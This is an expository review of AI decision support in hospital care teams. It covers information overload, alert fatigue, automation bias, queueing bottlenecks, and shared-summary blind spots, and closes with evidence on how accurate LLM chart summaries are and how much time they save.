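# AI Decision Support in Hospital Teams: Information Overload, Individual Gains and Team Performance

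## How hospital teams share information and where AI decision support comes in

AI decision support in hospitals is software that uses a learned model to filter, summarise, predict or recommend, while a clinician makes the decision. Unlike older hospital software, which follows rules written by people, a learned model gets its behaviour from past data. The software is appealing because staff have more test results, notes, messages and alerts than they can read, and the one that matters may be anywhere among them.

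Most AI decision support tools serve one user at a time, but a team cares for each hospital patient. What one member knows or does changes the next member's work.

### One patient, one day

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman came in overnight with pneumonia and now has a bed on a general medical ward. Staffing varies by country. On the Swedish medical ward described in *Patients’ experiences of ward rounds in a Swedish context*, four care teams share 28 beds, and each team has one nurse, one doctor and one junior doctor for seven patients. A junior doctor is still in training and is called a resident in the United States, or an intern in the first year. The senior doctor with final responsibility is called a consultant in Britain and an attending in the United States.

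The patient's nurse starts the day with a handover, in which the night nurse passes on responsibility for the patient and information about her. The day nurse then gives the patient her drugs and collects most of the new information, measuring her breathing, oxygen level, pulse, blood pressure and temperature and noticing whether she seems confused. Hospital doctors in *Structural Barriers and Cultural Bridges* described depending on nurses' continuous knowledge of patients, because they spend much less time with patients themselves.

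The doctors make the decisions, mostly on the morning round. On the Swedish ward, the doctor and nurse first discuss the patient, and then the doctor goes to the bedside, with the nurse if she has time. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024), an observer spent 230 hours on three English children's wards and saw only doctors and medical students on the rounds. The consultant led, a trainee wrote up the plan, and the nurses worked from the written plan and what they could pick up in conversation.

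Pharmacists check prescriptions, but the check tends to come late. On the English wards, a pharmacist was present for two or three hours a day, at times staff could not predict, and usually saw a prescription only after the first dose. One consultant recalled a patient whose drug reaction went unrecognised for three days, until the pharmacist came in on the Monday. At the five sites in *Benchmarking hospital clinical pharmacy practice using standardised key performance indicators (KPIs)*, a pharmacist had about 23 patients on the list, reviewed about 13 charts a day and contributed to the ward round for 3.7% of patients. Doctors can also repeat pharmacists' checks. Nearly nine in ten of the 209 doctors in *Experience and practices of doctors towards pharmacist medication reconciliation service*, a Malaysian survey, relied on the pharmacist's record of what a patient was taking, and a similar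 share still frequently asked the patient themselves.

Each profession also keeps its own information about the patient. The English doctors, nurses and pharmacists all carried a printed sheet known as "The Handover", but each group's sheet held different information.

Late in the evening our patient gets worse. Escalation means calling more senior or specialist help for a patient who may be deteriorating. Many hospitals prompt it with an early-warning score, a number that estimates the risk of getting worse and is updated from the patient's record. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* describes the British score, NEWS2. Our patient scores 2 for a breathing rate of 24 a minute, 2 for a systolic blood pressure of 95 and 2 for needing extra oxygen, so her total is 6. Staff respond to low totals by taking measurements more often and to high ones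 by calling a specialist response team. *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients* notes that staff should also escalate when the score is low but they are worried.

Nurses often escalate a concern to the shift coordinator, then to a doctor and, if needed, to the emergency team. Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, looked on the wards of an Australian hospital for cases where a patient's chart indicated a lower-level escalation but recorded none. Of 34 nurses, six had not realised that they should escalate, 13 had decided against it, and 15 had escalated but forgotten to record it. Software that reads only the record would not distinguish between these three groups.

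### How much there is to read

Information overload means having more information than one has the time and attention to process. Besides the quantity of data, *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* lists their frequency, complexity and quality as factors, along with the way record systems scatter them over many screens. The feeling of overload is hard to measure. *When better data meets better design*, a survey of physicians, started with five questionnaire items on overload but had to drop three because they did not fit the scale.

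Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients reached the emergency departments of one Wisconsin health system. The median rose from 5 notes in 2006, the year the electronic record arrived, to 359 in 2022. For patients admitted to an ordinary ward in 2022, it was 541 notes, or 95,411 words, nearly the length of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. These counts exclude laboratory and X-ray reports. An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, including reading.

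The record keeps growing during the hospital stay. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* reports that half the patients in a Mount Sinai Hospital sample had 15 or more progress notes. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* covers 244,131 vital-sign observations, about 32 per patient, on eight surgical, medical and rehabilitation wards at two hospitals. Much of the text in notes is copied from earlier ones. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, residents in one intensive care unit wrote the equivalent of three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day, and longer notes contained a larger share of copied text. Copying also carries errors forward. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) observed a resident discovering that a note still listed a feeding tube after its removal,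 because the text came from the day before. The surgeons in that study estimated that they spent three to four hours of a 12-hour shift in the record.

Message counts are harder to compare across hospitals. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, counted 1,519,445 pager messages over 111,346 admissions to one Tennessee hospital between 2018 and mid-2021, a median of 9 per admission. These were one-way pages, and two-way chat inside the record can produce far more messages. Goodson, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Async or Askew*, reviewed every message about one man with complicated medical and social needs, a case they acknowledge is extreme. They found 1,145 messages among 107 staff in 14 roles over his 15-day stay. The intern in charge handled about 51 a day for that patient alone.

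*Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (Xia, Lew and colleagues, 2025) describes more ordinary working conditions, on day shifts at 14 American hospitals in early 2023. The figures are medians per clinician per working day. Advanced practice providers are nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

| Role | Messages sent and received | Switches between patients' charts | Minutes in the record | Patients |
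|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctor | 51 | 141 | 324 | 6 |
| Advanced practice provider | 37 | 89 | 319 | 6 |
| Attending doctor | 30 | 107 | 282 | 8 |

Trainees had fewer patients than attendings but higher figures on all the other measures. They spent about 82 minutes longer in the record on days when they had four or more conversations at once than on days with no overlap. For attendings, the difference was 41 minutes. The analysis adjusted for patient numbers and message volume, but a difficult day could still cause both the overlapping conversations and the extra time.

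Juniors bear more of the load partly because of their position in the network. In *Effect of Smartphone-Based Messaging on Interns and Nurses*, Madabhushi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that each intern at a Boston hospital exchanged about 40 messages a day with nurses, while each nurse exchanged about 15 with interns. An intern there covers up to nine patients and a nurse up to four. Thirteen interns work during the day and two at night, and messages per intern peak at 10 pm, about when our patient's score goes up.

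The other part is knowledge. A consultant who has seen several hundred cases of pneumonia looks in the chart for the few things that would change the plan and can ignore the rest. A new doctor knows fewer such patterns and must weigh items one by one, so the same chart takes longer to work through. The evidence for this is mostly what clinicians report. A junior doctor on the English wards described first trying to remember a similar case, then asking colleagues, then the nurses, then Google. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024), nurses and doctors in Brisbane said that risk scores would have helped them most when they were starting out. Experiments with individual clinicians have tested whether software can make up for the missing patterns.

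### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind is the rule-based alert. Somebody writes a condition, such as a new prescription for a drug on the patient's allergy list, and a message appears whenever the record meets it. NEWS2 works similarly. Neither learns from data, so neither is AI in the sense above, but hospitals already have them, and much of what researchers know about the burden of warnings comes from them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) rightly distinguishes such alerts from bedside monitor alarms, which come from a sensor and need a different response.

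The second kind is risk prediction, in which a model trained on past patients estimates how likely an event is for a current patient. Epic, an electronic health record company, sells a model that predicts deterioration. Arvelo and colleagues built another from the wording and frequency of pager messages. They reasoned that staff might mention their worries in messages before the charted data showed a problem. The two models combined predicted better than either alone.

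Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of real events that the tool warned of. (Medical papers call them positive predictive value and sensitivity.) Looking 12 hours ahead, the combined model had a precision of 10% and a recall of 25%. It gave no warning in 97.9% of cases where nothing happened, but most of its warnings were still false because deterioration is rare. These rates imply that only about 93 in every 10,000 scores were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. The model flags 23 of those 93, along with 2.1% of the other 9,907, which is 208 false warnings. Hospitals can lower the warning threshold to catch more of the 93, but they will also get more false warnings.

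The third kind is the language model, software trained on huge amounts of text that can write. It can condense a patient's notes into a page or suggest a diagnosis or next step. Patterson and colleagues saw summaries as a promising solution to the 541-note problem, although in 2024 the median ward patient's file was too long for GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, to process at once. Later models accept far longer texts. One prescriber in Khan and Schnipper (2026), *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, wanted a language model to interpret alerts using the rest of the chart.

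All three kinds take up attention as well as saving it. Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts because many of them call for no action. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as both a behaviour (frequent overriding) and a shift from deliberate thinking to habit. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier work in which staff ignored up to 96% of alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that staff at one institution received 3.7 million interrupting alerts in six months of 2023. Eleven alert designs produced nearly half of the overrides, and staff overrode those alerts about 95% of the time. An override rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because clinicians are right to dismiss useless alerts.

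Verification work is the time spent checking what an AI tool has produced. If a summary saves a doctor ten minutes of reading but takes eight to check against the notes, the net saving is two minutes. Skipping the check risks automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking or missing what it fails to flag. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes seeing colleagues start antibiotics because an alert flagged a possible infection, and calls this an error of deference. A colleague, Brodkin, replies that tired doctors also fix on the wrong diagnosis without software, and that an alert may make them reconsider. Both argue from experience, and both could be right about different alerts.

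Researchers often use NASA-TLX to find out whether a tool reduces workload. On this questionnaire, people rate how demanding a task was, including its mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The ratings reflect how the work felt to one person, who may find a task easy and still get it wrong.

### Judging a tool by its user or by the team

Judging a tool by its NASA-TLX scores is part of what one can call personal-level optimisation, which means designing or judging a tool by its effect on one user's speed, accuracy or workload. Team-level optimisation means designing or judging it by what the whole care team achieves for its patients. This also involves task allocation, meaning who in the team does which work and with what authority.

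Blythe and colleagues asked users in Brisbane about a score that is rule-based, like NEWS2, and runs from 0 to 8 or more. Above set thresholds, the nurse must assess the patient and notify a doctor. Junior users said the score gave them backing when they called a senior and helped them frame the conversation. They also said a busy doctor could use it to decide whom to see first.

Alerts also affect other members of the team. The larger of the two hospitals had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, or roughly 410 a day, for some 116,000 admissions. One junior doctor described night-time calls about patients whose blood pressure always runs low and who feel perfectly well. Nurses repeated measurements unnecessarily. In Jones and colleagues' Australian hospital, a doctor who received many escalations said that they reduced his or her efficacy and attention and interrupted ward rounds and patient reviews.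 Several experienced nurses in Brisbane had also seen staff hold back when they suspected that a patient was getting worse, because the score had not reached the threshold. This is the other form of automation bias, and it puts patients at risk.

The score may still get help to some patients sooner, and that benefit might outweigh every wasted call. Interviews with 15 clinicians are not enough to show whether it does. They do suggest that individual gains may not add up to gains for the team, partly because an alert burdens the nurse who makes the call differently from the doctor who gets it at three in the morning. A study that follows only one of them will miss part of the burden.

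## Why gains for individuals may not add up to gains for the team

A tool can save a doctor an hour a day without getting any patient treated sooner. It can also help each team member notice more while the team as a whole misses more. This could happen mainly because work piles up at the next step, colleagues who rely on the same software make the same mistake, or people consult the software and stop consulting each other. Few researchers have tested these mechanisms in hospitals, so much of the argument rests on simple models, and the worked examples use made-up numbers.

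### Work piles up at the slowest step

Suppose a doctor needs 12 minutes per patient to review the day's results and change prescriptions, and a pharmacist then needs 15 minutes to check the changes. The doctor can finish five patients an hour but the pharmacist only four, so the team completes four and the pharmacist's queue grows by one an hour. If an AI summary halves the doctor's time to 6 minutes, the doctor can finish ten patients an hour, but the team still completes only four because the pharmacist is no faster, and the queue grows by six an hour.

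The pharmacist may also have to check text that the AI wrote. If this adds 3 minutes per patient, the pharmacist needs 18 minutes for each one, and output falls to 3.3 patients an hour. The team then gets through 17% fewer patients, even though the doctor is twice as fast.

The example assumes that the doctor always has another patient to start on and that neither person helps the other. A real ward has a fixed list of patients. If there are 20, the doctor works for four hours without the tool and the pharmacist finishes the last patient after 5 hours 12 minutes. With the tool, the doctor works for two hours and the pharmacist finishes after 5 hours 6 minutes. Patients' average wait for the pharmacist triples, from about 29 minutes to 86, but this does not harm them in itself, because each is still finished six minutes earlier. The extra checking does cause harm, because it delays the finish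 to 6 hours 6 minutes. Taking 6 minutes off the doctor's step does not raise output, but taking 3 minutes off the pharmacist's step would raise it to five patients an hour.

Kruik-Kollöffel, Moltman and colleagues (2024), in *Optimisation of medication reconciliation using queueing theory*, studied a real queue of this kind, without AI, at a 700-bed Dutch hospital. Pharmacy technicians draw up a correct list of each patient's medicines and go through the changes with the patient before discharge. Over three months, 36.9% of patients went home before the technicians had finished. In a computer model, phoning every patient instead of visiting saved a minute each time and cut that share from 37.2% to 32.8%. Without anyone working faster, moving one of the 12 technicians to the step where discharges were queueing cut it to about 23% in the model.

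The ranking of these options is more trustworthy than the percentages. The time estimates came from three experienced technicians, and the model poorly predicted the effect of a change the hospital actually made. When technicians in the emergency department started two and a half hours later, the share of unfinished discharges rose from 25.7% to 30.4%. The model predicted 37.0%, almost the same as its estimate for before the change. The pandemic had also changed the mix of patients in the meantime, which makes the comparison harder.

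Average times can mislead even at a single step. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that receives tasks at random and either does them by hand or checks an AI draft. Some errors slip through the check and come back later as extra work. With one hour of staff attention available per hour, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

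W = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

Here λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, T is the staff time one task takes, including corrections, and E means the average. Because T is squared, a few very long tasks lengthen everyone's wait out of proportion to their share of the work.

In one example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average and varies little. With AI, staff spend half an hour checking, but 15% of tasks come back and need more than two further hours, so the average is 0.85 hours. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes by hand and 60 with AI. The waits are equal at 0.76 tasks per hour, and at 0.9 they are about five hours by hand and three with AI. Including the time spent on the task itself, the totals at 0.6 tasks per hour are almost the same, at 110 minutes by hand and 111 with AI. On these figures, AI saves a lot of time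 when the team is very busy but none when it is quieter.

An overstretched team also has a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who weighs missed errors against delays will skip the check whenever the estimated chance of an error is below θ/(κK). K is the harm from a missed error, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the harm from keeping other tasks waiting, which rises with the queue. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, the queue lengthened, and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer let through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The threshold should be much lower in a hospital, where a missed error can kill a patient, but it would still rise on a busy night. To an observer, this would look like automation bias, even though the reviewer is making a sensible trade-off.

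The same model gives two conditions for AI to rescue an overloaded team. Checking time plus the expected time for corrections must be less than the time the task takes by hand, and enough of the tasks must go through the AI. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive every hour and a task done with AI takes an average of 0.85 hours of staff time, at least 61% of tasks must go through the AI to stop the queue growing. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as one pool of attention and use no hospital data, but their advice to log all the staff time a task takes, including later corrections, would still suit a hospital.

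*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper in economics, adds that the order of steps matters because automating one step brings larger gains when AI can also do the neighbouring steps. If software drafts the discharge letter, the medicines list and the referral, a doctor can check all three at the end instead of stopping after each. The time saved comes from removing the checks in between, which sometimes catch mistakes.

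### Two people can miss the same thing

Suppose a patient once reacted badly to an antibiotic, and the only mention of it is deep in her old notes. A doctor and a nurse each read the record, and each overlooks such a fact 10% of the time. If their lapses are independent, so one person's lapse makes the other's no more likely, both overlook it in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases.

Now suppose both read the same AI summary instead. In 5% of cases the summary omits the fact, and both miss it. In the other 95%, each overlooks the fact only 2% of the time because the text is short. Each person's miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. The rate at which both miss it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 5.0%.

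| Who reads what | Doctor misses the fact | Nurse misses the fact | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the record | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Both read only the summary | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Doctor reads the summary, nurse reads the record | 6.9% | 10% | 0.7% |

A study that tested the tool on one user at a time would find that misses fell by almost a third, but it would not detect the fivefold rise in the team's misses. If everyone relies on the same summary, it has to be as reliable as the pair was, so in this example it must omit the fact less than 1% of the time.

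In the last row, the team does better than it did without AI, but only if the nurse keeps reading the record. If she reads the record for some patients and only the summary for the rest, she must read it for 93% of patients to hold the joint rate at 1%, so the tool saves her almost no time. The figure in that row also depends on the summary's omissions being unrelated to how hard a fact is for people to find. If the software fails on the same badly scanned letter that a tired nurse would skip, the benefit shrinks. For example, if the nurse still misses 10% of such facts overall but 40% of those the summary leaves out, both miss the fact in 2.2% of cases.

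Human checks may not have been independent to begin with. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. Sutherland and colleagues saw the same habit on the English children's wards, where nurses lacked the time for separate checks and often thought them pointless for a familiar drug. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

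If the second person simply follows the first in 45% of cases, the pair already misses the fact about 5% of the time, and the shared summary doesn't make the team's performance any worse. A doctor and a nurse reading about the same patient are probably more independent than two nurses at a drug trolley, because they read for different reasons and look in different places, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

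Research on diagnosis gives some reason to value the independence that team members' judgments already have. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) notes from earlier work that pooled independent judgments are generally more accurate than the average group member's, and sometimes more accurate than the best member's. The benefit depends on who is in the pool. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* recommends choosing doctors for such groups by how accurate each of them is, for instance when they will read mammograms separately.

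### What the team knows between them

Hospital teams already cope with information overload by dividing up what each member needs to know. Psychologists call the result transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. An intern quoted in *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* said interns and registrars (more senior trainees) knew more of the day-to-day detail about a patient, while consultants contributed understanding and experience. *When curiosity counts more* divides transactive memory into three parts: members specialise, trust each other's specialist knowledge, and coordinate who does what. Trust saves time because people do not recheck everything a colleague tells them.

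A shared mental model is a common understanding of the situation that team members use to explain what is happening and predict what comes next. It complements transactive memory. A nurse and a doctor may know different things about our patient with pneumonia, but they need to agree that she is getting worse and that they should call intensive care next.

AI could become part of a team's transactive memory. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* notes that people often overlook what their teammates know, and proposes that software could track who has which expertise. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports an objection to treating technology as a memory partner. A colleague has some idea of what you already know and can tell you the rest, whereas a store of information has little or none. The paper adds that generative AI may be changing this.

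Staff must also know what information the software has. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* that a team's transactive memory has to include an accurate idea of what an AI has information about and when to trust it. A doctor who believes that a summary covers scanned letters from other hospitals, when it covers only typed notes, has no reason to check whether anything is missing.

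Dividing up knowledge works only if people tell each other what they know, and groups are poor at this. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave three-person teams of physicians two hypothetical cases. The researchers gave some of the facts to all three members and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the facts everyone had, and brought them up sooner. Yet the team's diagnosis improved only when members shared facts that no one else had.

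Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested 24 teams made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient. Teams made the wrong diagnosis significantly more often when the crucial facts were in only one version. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

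Facts that everyone on a team knows are more likely to come up than facts only one person knows, partly because of simple probability. If each of three people has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know comes up 88% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 50% of the time. Social factors widen this gap. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) lists reluctance to speak, leaving the effort to others, and preferring facts that support the option one already favours.

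AI might help teams share facts that only some members know. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five strangers choose a city to host a sporting event. The facts given to each member favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, the language model GPT-4o joined the chat every 90 seconds to encourage quiet members to contribute and to tally pros and cons. These groups shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator significantly improved groups' decisions.

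Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a newer model, GPT-5, which intervened only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument would help. They asked 138 groups of three people to pick the best of three job candidates. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so, both when the model wrote to the whole group and when it wrote privately to each member. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings.

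Groups without AI disclosed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.9 when the AI messaged members privately and 2.3 when it messaged everyone. Only the last figure was significantly higher than without AI. The task was also easier than the choice of a city, because the members' own facts pointed to different candidates, so the groups did not have to overcome a shared wrong favourite. Strangers typing to each other for a few minutes are also unlike a ward team with a hierarchy and a history. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that only a shared tool can help a group. However, each private assistant had read the whole group discussion, which would not be part of a summary of one patient's chart.

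Most hospital tools work from records, which leave out some of what a team knows. If a summary gives everyone the charted facts, those facts become, on the evidence above, more likely to dominate the conversation. An uncharted observation, such as the night nurse's impression that the patient is not quite herself, may still be known only to the nurse.

AI may also reduce conversation within the team. Shaikh and Eppich cite earlier research in which people working alongside AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that teams of people and AI exchange fewer social messages. This could help interns, who handle many messages. But *Collaborative Clinical Reasoning*, a review, suggests that thinking through a complicated case together spreads the mental work and helps clinicians spot their own biases. A doctor who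 gets a quick answer from software instead could avoid an interruption but lose that help.

Replacing a teammate with a more skilled machine can lower a team's performance. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with a team game on a Nintendo console, in which some teams were randomly given an automated co-worker. Team performance fell, even though the AI was better at the game than people are. Playing a console game is very different from treating pneumonia, so the experiment shows only that such a drop is possible.

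### The case that relief for one person helps everyone

The bottleneck example assumes that the doctor uses the saved time to see more patients, but the doctor could instead spend it on the same patients. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole. In the model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, which discusses the paper, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can think harder about difficult diagnoses.

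Using AI for one task can greatly improve the overall quality of care by freeing time for the others. Suppose a doctor has 12 minutes per patient and spends four each on reading the notes, seeing the patient and agreeing the plan with the nurse. Each task needs six minutes to be done perfectly, and its quality falls in proportion to any shortfall. Each task then has a quality of 0.67, and multiplying the three gives an overall quality of 0.30. If an AI reads the notes as well as the hurried doctor did, the doctor can spend six minutes on each of the other tasks, and overall quality rises to 0.67. If the doctor spends two of the saved minutes checking the AI's work, it is still 0.46. On these assumptions, the patient benefits even if the AI is somewhat worse than the doctor at reading notes, and the doctor has more time to talk with the nurse.

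The doctor could also use the time saved to help the pharmacist. In the bottleneck example, the two steps take 21 minutes per patient once the doctor has the tool. If the pair could split that work evenly, they would finish 5.7 patients an hour instead of four. Professional rules limit how much of the work they can share, and doctors who check their own prescriptions do not provide an independent check.

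Junior staff may benefit most when AI makes it easier to speak up. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human-AI teaming* that people keep quiet about their doubts mainly for social reasons, such as fear of embarrassment or of conflict with a colleague. It may be easier to tell a consultant that the software has flagged something than to say that the consultant is wrong. In their simulation with 45 intensive care teams, members of the better teams tended to voice doubts right after consulting the AI. Junior staff in Brisbane likewise said that an early-warning score gave them backing when they called a senior. But Bienefeld and colleagues worry that people may come to hide behind the technology and stop voicing their own doubts. If that happened, a nurse would not speak up about a patient who looks ill but has a normal score.

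AI may also give staff knowledge from other professions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on developing product ideas at a large company, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues found that professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. A junior doctor on a night shift with no pharmacist might benefit in the same way. Córdova and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding that individuals with AI did about as well as teams without it, but that giving AI to teams made no significant difference. This is better evidence for using AI where a colleague is missing than for adding it to a complete team.

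Finally, AI could let everyone work from the same information. On the English wards, doctors, nurses and pharmacists each carried a different handover sheet, and facts could get lost between them. Hsu (2026), in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, suggests that if several professionals can see the same AI recommendations, less information will go missing and coordination may improve. In one example, the blood pressure of a patient with pneumonia suddenly drops, and the software alerts an intensive care doctor and sends a summary written for that doctor's needs. Hsu acknowledges that there is little empirical data on AI and health care teamwork.

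When everyone relies on the same summary, the team loses independent checks. Whether the summary still helps overall depends on how well people communicated before. The joint-miss calculation counted the team as safe if either person noticed the old antibiotic reaction, which assumes that the nurse always tells the doctor. If she notices the reaction but never passes it on, the doctor remains unaware of it in 10% of cases without the tool and 6.9% with it. If she always passes it on, the figures are 1% and 5%. By this calculation, if nobody reads the full record, a shared summary helps when the nurse passes on what the doctor missed less than 43% of the time, and does harm when she does so more often.

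### Observations that would tell the two apart

Workload questionnaires will not show whether individual gains add up to gains for the team. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups with AI got the right answer far more often than groups without it, but NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ between the two. A tool could also lower the scores of everyone who uses it while their colleagues' work piles up. Researchers would need to follow each patient's care across the whole team.

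| What to observe | If the gain stays with the user | If the gain reaches the team |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a doctor's decision to the patient receiving the treatment | No shorter, although the doctor finishes sooner | Shorter |
| Time that pharmacists and nurses spend per patient, including corrections | Longer | The same or shorter |
| Important facts that nobody on the team noticed | More, although each person misses fewer | Fewer |
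| Who still opens the original record | Hardly anyone | At least one person for nearly every patient |
| Facts known to one person that reach the others, especially facts not in the record | Fewer | More |
| What users do with the time they save | Take on more patients or paperwork | Spend it with patients and colleagues |

Some data on how a team works is easy to collect, because electronic records hold the times of prescriptions, pharmacist checks and drug doses, and log who opened which note. Data on conversations is harder to collect. Shaikh and Eppich note that the standard scales for rating teamwork in simulations were designed for people working with people, and do not measure whether staff draw out information from an AI or override it wisely.

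To count the facts that everybody missed, researchers have to know which facts were there to find. They could, for example, place important facts in simulated records and leave some of them out of the summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint misses from 1% to 5%, a study would need about 280 cases with the tool and 280 without. Detecting the fall in one person's misses from 10% to 6.9% would take more than 1,200 cases in each group. Researchers should also assign whole teams to use the tool or not, because doctors without it will still be affected if they share a ward with doctors who have it.

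## Experiments with individual clinicians: does AI reduce overload, and for whom?

Most experiments on AI decision support test one clinician working alone on one patient's data, with no queue. They cannot detect work piling up at the pharmacy, but they can test whether the tool helps its user, which the argument about teams has so far assumed. Researchers measure perceived workload, time spent and decision accuracy, and a tool can improve one of these without improving the others.

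### Reading the record with a language model

A language model can take over some of the reading in two ways. For a record summary, the hospital writes a fixed instruction, such as "draft the discharge summary", and the model writes the draft from the patient's notes and results. With record chat, a clinician asks a question, such as whether the patient has had chemotherapy recently, and the model answers from the record.

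Stanford's hospitals built a system called ChatEHR that does both. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user picks a date range and document types, and the software passes those parts of the record to a language model along with the question. If the text is too long for the model to take in at once, the software splits it. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds. One user had a lymph node sample that was identified only as cancer after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside the hospital, and a specialist review then settled the type of cancer.

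Other systems search the record instead of loading all of it. Scout, from Duke University, plans a search, collects the relevant notes and results, and links each statement in its answer to the source passage. In Tokyo, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (*EHR-MCP*, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a hospital's record and tested it on six infection-control tasks with eight patients. The model did less well on a complex task that involved calculations over time.

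Staff at Stanford also found events in the wrong order when they reviewed summaries from the pilot by hand. The other common errors were mixed-up numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread plans, such as a lung investigation described as a heart one. Shah and colleagues then analysed 719 summaries that clinicians had requested in late 2025. They counted a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the record supported it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and half the summaries had no more than one error of either kind.

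These rates may be too high because they come from an automated count. The Duke team used a modified version of the same method on Scout and then checked 187 statements by hand. Of the 17 that the software had flagged as unsupported, 11 were in the record and two more were correct but lacked a proper link. That left four errors, or about 2% of the statements checked.

The method also cannot detect omissions. It breaks a summary into statements and looks each one up in the record, so a fact that the summary leaves out never gets checked. Omissions are a particular danger for overloaded staff, because a reader can spot an odd statement and look it up, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing fact. In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, doctors who gave feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (Stanford University,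 2026).

The doctors rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 21 as having mild potential and one as having moderate potential. The summary rated moderate described a patient's switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that this posed no risk, but a doctor reading the summary could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment.

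Results also depend on whose work the software summarises. Before ChatEHR, Stanford piloted summaries for doctors at an ear, nose and throat clinic, and about two-thirds were usable. In a parallel pilot of shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight was usable.

### Time saved and time that people think they saved

Doctors in the Stanford discharge pilot thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the logged savings were much smaller. According to the medical information service epocrates, median documentation time fell for five of the seven doctors, by 2.9 minutes at most, and the change was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the doctors still felt the tool saved them time, and they described the main benefit as mental relief. The relief may be real, but hospitals should not base staffing plans on the doctors' ten-minute estimate.

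Shah and colleagues' estimate for ChatEHR has the same weakness, because it assumes that each answer saves ten minutes of searching, which nobody measured. About 100 people a day ask roughly three questions each, so the estimated saving is 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year.

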